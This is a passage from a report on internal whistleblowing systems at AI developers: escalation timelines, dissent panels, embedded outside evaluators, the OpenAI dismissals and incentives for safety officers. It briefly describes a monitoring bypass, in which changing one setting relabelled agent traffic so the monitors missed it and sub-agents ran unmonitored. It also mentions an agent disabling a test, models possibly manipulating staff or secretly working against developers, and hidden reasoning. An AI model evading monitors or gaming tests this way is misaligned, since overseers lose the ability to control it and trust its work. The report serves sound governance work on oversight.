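A company also has to decide what happens while senior people review a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a future US government project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. In her proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by calling one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the question would go to the board a few hours later. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

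A disgruntled employee could sabotage a project by pausing it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that requiring senior approval to continue a pause after the first hour would limit the damage. A more cautious project could let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to consider quickly. For an AI company, the better choice probably depends on how disruptive an hour's delay would be. Stopping one coding agent causes so little disruption that any engineer could be allowed to do it.

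Less urgent reports need a deadline that triggers escalation even if everyone is busy. In the engineer's case, the technical reviewer could have until Thursday evening to decide whether the disabled test matters. If the reviewer hasn't recorded an answer in the case register by then, the register automatically notifies the accountable executive, and the company holds the launch.

The person handling the case should not be able to restart the time limit for escalation. An extension should require a reason and the agreement of someone at the next level. The time limit should still apply after a manager promises a repair, because otherwise a company can close the report without ever making the repair.

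**Disagreement with the outcome.** Suppose the reviewer answers on time that the test has given too many false alarms to be useful, but the engineer thinks the reviewer looked only at last month's alarms and missed two genuine ones in the spring.

As AIWI noted, OpenAI's 2026 policy describes no appeal route. It also doesn't give employees who disagree with an outcome a direct path to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy states that some concerns may not be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction, which is reasonable, since some concerns are mistaken. But without an appeal, an employee has to either drop the matter or go to an outside authority, which is a large step to take over two overlooked alarms.

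The company could allow one appeal within five working days, to someone who had no part in the decision, but only if the employee can point to overlooked evidence or a mistake in the reasoning. An appeal should delay a launch only when the possible harm is serious or hard to reverse, because otherwise one determined employee could delay every launch.

### How many reports reach the board

Each level of the ladder can also stop a report. Suppose a serious report has to pass the local officer, the central office, the accountable executive and the safety committee before it reaches the board. If each of the four passes on 80% of the serious reports it receives, the share that gets through is

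**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41**

So the board hears about only 41% of serious reports, even though each level below it passes on most of those it receives. For 90% to reach the board, each level would have to pass on more than 97%.

A second route to the board can help. If it also fails 59% of the time, independently of the first, both routes fail for about 35% of serious reports (0.59 × 0.59), and the other 65% reach the board by at least one route.

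In practice, reporting routes are seldom independent. OpenAI's Integrity Line, for example, leads back to Compliance. Two routes can end with the same executive or depend on the same few experts, who may all believe that the permission test is useless. On a secret project, the people on both routes may lack clearance to read the evidence. An engineer who fears being recognised may use neither route.

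A second route helps less when both routes share an obstacle. Suppose 30% of serious reports would fail on both routes because they threaten a launch that the same executive wants, while each route still delivers 41% overall. Adding the second route then raises the total to 58%, compared with 65% if the routes failed independently.

| Arrangement | Serious reports that reach the board |
|---|---|
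| One route with four levels | 41% |
| One route with two levels | 64% |
| Two independent routes with four levels each | 65% |
| The same two routes, when 30% of reports would fail on both | 58% |
| One route with four levels, plus an independent direct line with one gatekeeper | 88% |

These percentages are illustrative because no AI company has published real ones. They suggest that removing two levels helps about as much as building a second route, and that a short direct line helps much more than either. The direct line's gatekeeper could be a lawyer or investigator who works for the board committee and does not report to management.

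Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, propose that a company's ethics board could be another contact point for whistleblowers, advising them on how to protect themselves and taking the case to the directors' risk committee. They think staff would trust such a board more than other parts of the company if it were independent of management. But they warn that the role is delicate, that the board could easily make things worse, and that at least one member would need relevant experience.

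A company could also look for problems that nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set a goal of keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development work and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. Such a search might find the disabled test even if the engineer kept quiet. It might also reveal which engineer had been looking into the lead's summary, so the company would have to keep the results away from managers who might retaliate.

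The levels still have a purpose, because part-time directors cannot study every complaint in a large company and many reports turn out to be minor. A sensible compromise is to give the board committee a one-line entry for every safety report, including those closed at a lower level, and a full account of any that meets a trigger. Directors could then ask for the file on a report that management had dismissed. A large developer must collect some of this material anyway for the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires.

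### Dissent channels that produce an answer

The engineer's appeal over the test would be a safety disagreement, and several US government agencies have dissent channels for such disputes. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes between channels that only report a dissenting view to leaders, who have little obligation to respond, and channels that try to resolve the dispute. She recommends the second kind for a government AGI project because the most important disputes there would probably be technical.

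Her main model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinions process. An employee might use it to argue, for example, that a plant's safety systems could fail. A three-person panel reviews the case. Ideally, its members are experts in the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. An employee who wants to remain anonymous can have someone else present the case. Employees can appeal if the panel's decision does not address their concern.

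Hastings-Woodhouse does not report how often panels agreed with employees or how often the agency changed its mind as a result, so her account is a good source for the steps but not evidence that they lead to safer decisions. She notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using government dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened despite formal bans. The government's Office of Special Counsel has also said it is "untested" whether whistleblower law covers people who use these channels.

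An AI company could copy the process with few changes. For the engineer's appeal, the central office would choose a panel of three people with no stake in the launch, including at least one who understands automated testing. The engineer and the first reviewer would each explain their view, and the panel would answer in writing, with reasons, before the launch. Contractors should be able to use the channel too.

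The local officer would make a natural surrogate because, as an adviser, the officer already knows the engineer's concern and does not have to be neutral in a technical dispute. In a team of eight, though, using a surrogate may not keep the engineer anonymous.

The panel also needs some authority. If it can only advise, an executive who rejects its advice should have to explain why in writing to the board committee, because otherwise the process would only record that an engineer disagreed.

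The workload is manageable. If each panel takes three people two days, twenty disputes a year would use 120 working days, about half of one full-time post. Finding three qualified people who did not help make the original decision is harder, especially on a restricted project. A small company may need to bring in an outside expert.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works inside an AI company and has access similar to an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. Other industries have long had similar arrangements. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

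Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The evaluator found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitors no longer covered it. Because of another fault, some agents started by other agents went unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that fault within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

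METR's public report on the pilot did not describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix the faults. In the second pilot, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach for six days.

The companies have since promised much more, though all of it remains voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving an outside team continuing access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged employee-level access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, leaders of several major developers also signed an accord at the White House this autumn that commits them to independent outside auditors.

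Anthropic has gone furthest in keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions.

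Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will also be an evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against this kind of commercial tie, according to Tom's Guide.

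OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The projects are useful but limited. For example, six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and can talk to only some of the staff. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

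By early December 2026, one developer had given one outside organisation close to employee-level access, and another had agreed to several narrower pilots.

### Whether evaluators can hear staff concerns

Embedded evaluators might give staff a way to report concerns without going through management. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell evaluators things informally, perhaps including concerns they have not raised with their managers. They list this as a risk for developers, who have less control over what evaluators learn, but they also see interviews as a way to check whether a company's written account is true. The presence of evaluators may also lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see.

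Anthropic's terms seem to allow such conversations. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for information in the excluded categories. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. The published terms do not show whether Anthropic has agreed to keep such interviews from managers.

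OpenAI's terms make the route much weaker. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also stop Apollo from publishing an engineer's account of a private conversation with the lead, which might have no other proof.

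Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who hear serious concerns report them first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Particularly serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government body. They concede that reporting to government may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, because companies might refuse to take part. They also want agreements to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, in case the agreed route fails.

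This escalation process suits faults in a monitoring system better than complaints about people. If the engineer tells an evaluator that the lead hid the disabled test, the evaluator can examine the agent and the launch process but has no authority to investigate the lead. A concern about the Responsible Scaling Officer would also have to skip the first step.

Talking to an evaluator may not protect the engineer legally either, because METR is not one of the outside recipients that SB 53 names. The conversation also might not start the company's deadlines for answering a report.

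A local officer should therefore present evaluators as an additional route. Before the engineer speaks to one, the officer can explain what information the engineer may not share, whether the evaluator has promised confidentiality, and how to file a formal report as well. The company can help by letting evaluators see the case register with names removed. They could then check whether the disabled test was an isolated case and whether reports of similar failures ever reached the board.

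## How company authority and incentives affect officers and reporters

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had been pressing the company to work more closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers say this was a pretext. AI company employees deciding whether to raise a concern or serve as a local officer will probably have the case in mind.

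### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute began with a leak to The Information, a technology news site, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation within weeks. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named this person as Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR examine the Hugging Face breach, and suspected him of the leak. Greenblatt denies it. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

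OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of violations of its information-handling rules. Its research leaders then wrote, in a 9 October statement reprinted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator.

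Each researcher reports a different explanation from the company. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says a manager told him, without giving details or putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

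Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had been promoting an agreement among AI companies not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot see. He says he removed company secrets from his proposal and had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

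On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to The Information and argued that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while Korbak was working on it. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day, and an internal memo "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

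The two sides still disagree about what information the researchers mishandled, which rules they broke and whether their safety work had anything to do with the decision. OpenAI has published no evidence, and the researchers can describe only what they did and what the company told them. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can dismiss someone for a real breach that it would have forgiven in a less outspoken employee.

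To test for that, OpenAI's board committee could find out how the company treated other staff who had used Signal with outside contacts. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If many colleagues did the same and received only a reminder, the researchers' account becomes more plausible. OpenAI's account becomes more plausible if it had already dismissed people for the same thing when they had no record of raising concerns. Outsiders do not have the personnel records to make this comparison.

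Written allegations would also have narrowed the dispute. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Under the Australian research guide, they would have seen the allegations and relevant evidence and could have replied before anyone made a finding.

Critics see the case as proof that AI companies cannot police themselves. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who leads AIWI, and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. They assume that the information was of a kind OpenAI had agreed to share. Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals can discourage other staff. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

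### Clear rules on outside contact

On either account, staff cannot tell where the limit is. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished conduct that had been normal a month earlier. If OpenAI is right, its policies were clear, but colleagues still do not know what to avoid because it has kept the details of the breach private. If the engineer asked a local officer, "May I tell METR about the disabled test?", the officer would have to guess, and either of them could lose their job if the guess was wrong.

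A usable rule would name the outside organisations, the kinds of information staff may not share, the approved messaging apps and the person who gives permission. Anthropic's rule for METR partly does this by listing the categories of information that staff must withhold.

OpenAI's arrangements since November show that a clear rule can still discourage people from talking. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo Research, one of its four embedded assessors. If anyone else contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. The rule is easy to follow, but an engineer cannot use it to raise a concern in confidence, because OpenAI learns who tried to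 talk.

Permission should be in writing. Balesni says he had authorisation and kept his managers informed, but a manager may later remember a conversation differently or deny that it covered a particular document. A local officer could send an engineer's question about permission to the central office and get a written answer within one working day. The company would promise not to discipline anyone who honestly followed that answer. The rule should also say that nobody needs permission to contact a public authority.

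The phone searches also affect local officers. An officer who exchanges messages with worried colleagues on a personal phone may have to show those messages to security staff during an unrelated leak inquiry. Officers should keep case messages and notes in a separate, restricted system. Security investigators should need approval from a lawyer for the board committee before opening it, and should see only material relevant to their inquiry.

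### Pressures on an officer

An officer's own manager, who sets their pay, writes their performance review and recommends them for promotion, is a more common source of pressure than a security investigation, which most officers will never face. Suppose the officer handling the engineer's case works for a manager who is waiting for the new coding agent. The manager could put pressure on the officer without making a threat, by writing in the annual review that the officer "got distracted from the roadmap". The officer would find it hard to prove that this was a punishment.

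In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues studied technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies use to reward people, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these workers depended on. Ali and colleagues concluded that people who raised ethical problems took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. The study predates today's agents and stock market listings, but a local officer would have a similar difficulty in performance reviews, because a prevented harm does not appear in anyone's metrics.

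Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which is an average of about $44 million each. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more, so many recent hires probably have far less than the average. An officer with an average holding would lose about $440,000 on paper if the share price fell 1%.

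Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company could distort decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that founders and employees could work together to neutralise the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over safety. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders would have to agree to dissolve the trust.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Few of Anthropic's own employees could meet that standard. Once a company is publicly listed, a serious safety report may be inside information, and an officer who hears one and then sells shares could face an insider trading case. Officers should therefore sell shares only on a schedule they set in advance.

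Money does not decide everyone's conduct. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The question may discourage some candidates who care mainly about money, but candidates can easily give a good answer before their shares are worth anything.

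**Competition.** In September OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, after staff saw online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. In a company that reacts this quickly to a rumour about a rival, an officer who asks for a week's delay can expect to be told that the rival will launch first. A New York Times article from the same month, reprinted in the Irish Times, reported that AI companies also worried about Chinese competitors and about breaking antitrust law if they agreed with each other to slow down.

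Officers can respond by quoting their company's leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that companies must improve AI models more slowly, and Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But both statements are about the whole industry, so a manager can accept them and still refuse to delay a particular launch.

**Secrecy.** The safety question at OpenAI was whether new model designs would hide a model's reasoning, and those designs are among the company's most closely guarded secrets. An officer with such a concern cannot ask a friend on another team for a second opinion without risking a breach of confidentiality. The natural person to ask is the central investigator already cleared for that project.

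Since the summer, many staff have discussed their worries outside official channels. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September over the dangers of AI, and employees of several companies then shared their views in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, according to The Irish Times. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the debate inside the two companies, based on interviews with more than two dozen sources. Staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

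People who talk to journalists are not a representative sample, so these reports do not show how many employees share the fear. But 394 OpenAI employees signed this summer's petition for a slower pace of AI development, according to the dismissed researchers. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than complaining alone. Local officers could offer some of the same safety by accepting joint reports from several people, so that nobody has to come forward first.

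### How sure an officer should be before passing a report up

Pressure affects how much evidence an officer wants before taking a report to anyone senior. A simple calculation shows how far the officer's standard can differ from the company's. It applies to reports the officer is free to pass on because a colleague has either reported formally or agreed to have the report passed on.

Let *p* be the chance that a report is serious, *C* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the loss if it is serious and nobody acts. Holding it back costs the company *p* × *L* on average, so a review is worthwhile when

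**p > C / L**

If a review takes 20 hours and missing a serious problem is as bad as losing 5,000 hours, the company should want to see any report with more than a 0.4% chance of being serious (20 / 5,000, or 1 in 250). If reviewers recognise only 80% of serious problems, each review is less useful and the threshold rises to 0.5%.

The officer faces different consequences from the company. Suppose passing a report up always brings the officer 10 units of trouble, such as an angry team lead and an awkward performance review. Holding it back brings 100 units, but only if the report turns out to be serious. An officer who considers only this trouble will pass the report up only when the chance that it is serious exceeds 10 / 100, or 10%, which is 25 times the company's threshold.

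If each of 100 reports has a 3% chance of being serious, reviewing them all would take the company 2,000 hours and save it 15,000 on average. But the officer would hold back every one, because they would lose 10 units by passing a report on and only 3, on average, by holding it back.

The officer's threshold is even higher if withheld reports may never come to light. If only half of the serious ones do, the officer expects half as much trouble from staying silent, and the threshold rises to 20%. The table shows how different rules change the result. All the numbers are invented. The fourth and fifth rows each add a rule to the row above.

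| Situation | Trouble from passing it up | Trouble if a held-back report proves serious | Chance that this comes to light | Officer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| No shared register or bypass route | 10 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| A register and a bypass route | 10 | 100 | 90% | 11% |
| Someone outside the team also reviews the officer's pay | 4 | 100 | 90% | 4.4% |
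| Officers must also pass up every formal safety report | 1 | 100 | 90% | 1.1% |
| Harsher punishment alone | 10 | 2,500 | 100% | 0.4% |

Punishment can in theory close the gap, but the penalty would have to be 25 times as large, and few people would then volunteer for the job. Making it easier to pass reports up works better. A fixed duty to pass on every report helps because the officer can truthfully tell the team lead, "I have to send all of these," which gives the lead less reason to take it personally.

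A duty like this could flood the central office with trivial reports. At NAVEX's higher benchmark, a company of 5,000 people would receive about 110 reports a year. If each took 20 hours, the total would be 2,200 hours, or about 1.3 full-time posts. A large AI developer can afford that, although it would need more staff if officers also forwarded every passing remark.

In practice nobody can tell a 0.4% chance from a 2% chance. An officer can instead ask, "Could I explain in two sentences why this is almost certainly harmless?" If the answer is no, the officer should escalate the report. For the engineer's disabled test, the officer could not give that explanation on Monday morning, because nobody had yet checked what else the agent had done.

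The company's own threshold may also be too high for everyone else. If an accident would mostly hurt outsiders and the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, its executives might count the loss as 500 hours instead of 5,000, which would raise their threshold to 4%. Better incentives for local officers cannot correct this, because the people they report to would also undervalue the reports. Legal duties to report dangerous incidents can help, as can directors who do not depend on the share price.

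### Whether staff should report internally at all

AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice that insiders should generally avoid internal reporting channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. AIWI itself recommends getting independent legal advice before taking a high-stakes concern further.

Their case rests partly on gaps in the law. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason, provided the real reason is legal. A company's promise not to retaliate usually creates no enforceable right unless the policy or contract says otherwise. An employee who loses a job may also lose unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made this point about OpenAI's staff in late 2025. AIWI advises people to check their equity agreements for clawback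 terms, which let a company take back shares or money.

The Supreme Court's 2018 Digital Realty ruling leaves another gap. The Dodd-Frank Act bars retaliation against people who report securities violations, but the Court held that this protection covers only those who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who is fired after reporting only to their employer cannot use it.

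The ruling concerns only one securities statute. SB 53, California's older whistleblower law and the EU Directive all protect some internal reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud internally, which matters more now that Anthropic is listed. That act would help the engineer only if the misleading launch summary was also part of deceiving shareholders. Employees who raise a safety disagreement that involves no lawbreaking may still have no protection.

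AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues on retaliation cases under federal law, in which more than nine in ten of the whistleblowers had raised the problem inside their company. Most people report internally first, so this figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous. Suppose 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report internally and 50 go straight to an authority. If 100 suffer retaliation and 90 of them had reported internally, the rate is about 9.5% for internal reporters (90 of 950) and 20% for the others (10 of 50). With other numbers, internal reporters could have the higher rate.

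The main argument for internal reporting is that the company can act soonest. Its incident team can cut the agent's permissions on Monday afternoon, while a regulator may take weeks to answer. Internal reporting is also the only realistic route for many concerns too small or too uncertain for an authority. The Transformer article's author, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, says almost all of them tried an official channel before they approached the media. They went to the company first and it failed them, and a better response might have kept the problem from growing.

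For an ordinary problem with an agent, the engineer should probably start inside the company. But if the report accuses senior executives, the company has a record of punishing people who report, or the engineer has a lot to lose, the engineer should see an independent lawyer first, and may decide to report to an authority on the same day as to the company. A local officer should say this plainly in the first conversation, without giving legal advice. The company could pay for two hours with an outside lawyer the engineer chooses, and should not ask what they discussed.

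### Protecting officers and the people who come to them

Retaliation can come long after a case closes. OpenAI may contact people 30 to 45 days after closure, but an engineer who reports a team lead in March may not get a poor performance rating until December. The central office should therefore compare the engineer's rating, pay and promotion with those of similar colleagues at the next two annual reviews, and do the same for the officer. Statistics will show little with so few people involved, so someone has to read the reasons for a low rating and check whether the manager had made the same criticism before the report.

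Officers also need protection from dismissal. The EU's data protection law sets a precedent by forbidding companies to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job. An AI company could promise that only a board committee may remove a local officer before their term ends. The promise has to cover dismissal from the company as well as removal from the role, or an executive could get rid of an officer by finding fault with their ordinary engineering work.

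Some officers will leak secrets or abuse their position, and the company must be able to stop them. Management could suspend an officer's access at once, then give the officer and the board committee the written allegations and evidence within five working days. The committee would hear the officer's reply and compare the proposed penalty with how the company had treated similar breaches by others. Until the committee decides, the officer would keep their pay and their shares would continue to vest. The same review should apply to anyone with an open safety report, and to employees whose job is to work with outside evaluators.

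| Protection | What it guards against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay review by someone outside the officer's management chain | A manager who quietly lowers a rating or blocks a promotion | The reviewer still relies on the manager for facts about the officer's ordinary work |
| A fixed term, with the central office deciding on renewal | A manager who ends the role after an unwelcome report | The officer returns to the same team afterwards, so pay reviews must continue for two years |
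| Removal or dismissal only by a board committee | An executive who dismisses an officer for an unrelated or minor breach | Directors may trust management's account unless they have their own lawyer |
| Continued pay and vesting during a review | The threat of losing a fortune before anyone has tested the allegation | It does not help if the committee sides with management |
| Restricted case notes | A leak inquiry that exposes the people who confided in an officer | A court or regulator can still demand the notes |
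| An outside lawyer for the officer | Having to rely on lawyers who represent the company | The company pays, so the officer must choose the lawyer |

With a network of ten advisers, the board committee would rarely have to consider such a case. Volunteers who act only as information points take no case details, so the first two protections are probably enough for them. The company should write the protections into each officer's employment contract, because an officer may not be able to enforce a promise made only in a policy.

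## Testing whether the network works

After a company appoints its officers and writes their protections into contracts, it still has to find out whether staff use the network and whether their reports change anything. Most companies start by counting reports and outcomes. These counts are useful, but almost all of them can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

### What the usual measures mean

| Measure | A rise may mean | A fall may mean | What helps to tell which |
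|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | More problems, or more trust in the network | Fewer problems, or staff who are afraid or don't know the channels | A survey asking who saw a problem and kept quiet |
| Share substantiated | Better investigations, or staff who report only when certain | Weaker investigations, or staff who come forward earlier with less proof | An outsider's reading of closed cases |
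| Days to close | Overloaded investigators, or harder cases | Efficient work, or hasty closures | Successful appeals and reopened cases |
| Share anonymous | More fear, or a better-known anonymous channel | More trust, or frightened staff who have stopped reporting | The numbers of named and anonymous reports |
| Share that bypass the local officer | Distrust of an officer, or staff who know their options | Trust in the officers, or a bypass route nobody has heard of | Comparing teams, and asking people why |
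| Retaliation complaints | More punishment, or more willingness to complain about it | Better protection, or victims who have left | Later ratings, pay and departures of people who reported |
| Share who would report again | Better handling, or unhappy people who didn't answer | Worse handling, or more reports that turned out to be mistaken | The response rate, and answers split by outcome |

Some executives treat any report as bad news. Compliance officers told the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch that many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports. They pointed out in a 2018 article for NAVEX that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees about the reporting system or by making them uncomfortable using it.

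Investigators substantiated 46% of reports in 2024 across the organisations in NAVEX's database, according to TechTarget's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025). An AI company should separate its reports by type before comparing itself with that figure. Reports of model misbehaviour will push its share up, because the incident team can usually confirm from the logs that, for example, an agent disabled a test. Safety disagreements give investigators nothing to substantiate, so for those the company could count how often the reviewer changed the decision.

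Closing times need similar care. Ervine reports that the median in the NAVEX database rose from 21 days to 28 in 2025, while the share of cases open for more than 100 days fell. A company that tracks only its median would miss this kind of improvement among its slowest cases. In the engineer's case, the incident team cut the agent's permissions on the first day, but the investigation of the lead could reasonably take a month. Averaging the two times would hide how long the danger lasted, which matters most. The company should also count how many concerns about a launch were answered before the launch.

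A fall in the share of anonymous reports can be misleading. Compliance Week's *Best practices for maintaining a healthy incident response program* notes that many anonymous reports may be a sign that employees don't trust the programme, so a lower share can look like progress. But if a company receives 30 named and 30 anonymous reports one year, then 30 named and 10 anonymous the next, the anonymous share falls from 50% to 25% because there are 20 fewer anonymous reports, with no increase in named ones.

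Some staff should be bypassing their local officer and reporting directly to the central office, because officers sometimes have conflicts of interest. If nobody in a company of 5,000 has done so for two years, staff may not know that they can. If most reports from one team go straight to the central office while other teams use their officers, the central office should find out why. The officer may be too close to the team lead.

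The share of people who say they would report again shows how the process felt to them. In the NHS, this share fell by nine points over six years while guardians' cases more than doubled, so a network can grow while a larger share of its users are disappointed. The figure also depends on who answers. If 12 of 20 reporters reply and nine of them would do it again, the company can announce 75%, but the share among all 20 could be from 45% to 85%. People who have left the company are the least likely to receive the questionnaire and may have the most to say. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, suggests that companies also track what share of whistleblowers leave after reporting.

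### Whether more reports are good news

The best evidence that a high volume of reports can be a good sign comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They analysed NAVEX data on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Of these reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting.

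Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower. This suggests that the number of reports doesn't mainly reflect how much is going wrong, since companies with more reports would then have had more legal trouble later.

Their summary of an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), covers over 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread between companies. Over the next three years, the heavier users had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators, so there was no sign that encouraging staff to report problems internally led more of them to go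 to regulators.

Stubben and Welch think the most likely explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. That is plausible, but they could not test it directly, because no one assigned companies at random to receive more reports. Well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue. This is consistent with the study's findings that companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable, and that companies with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences between companies, but they could not measure everything that makes a company well run.

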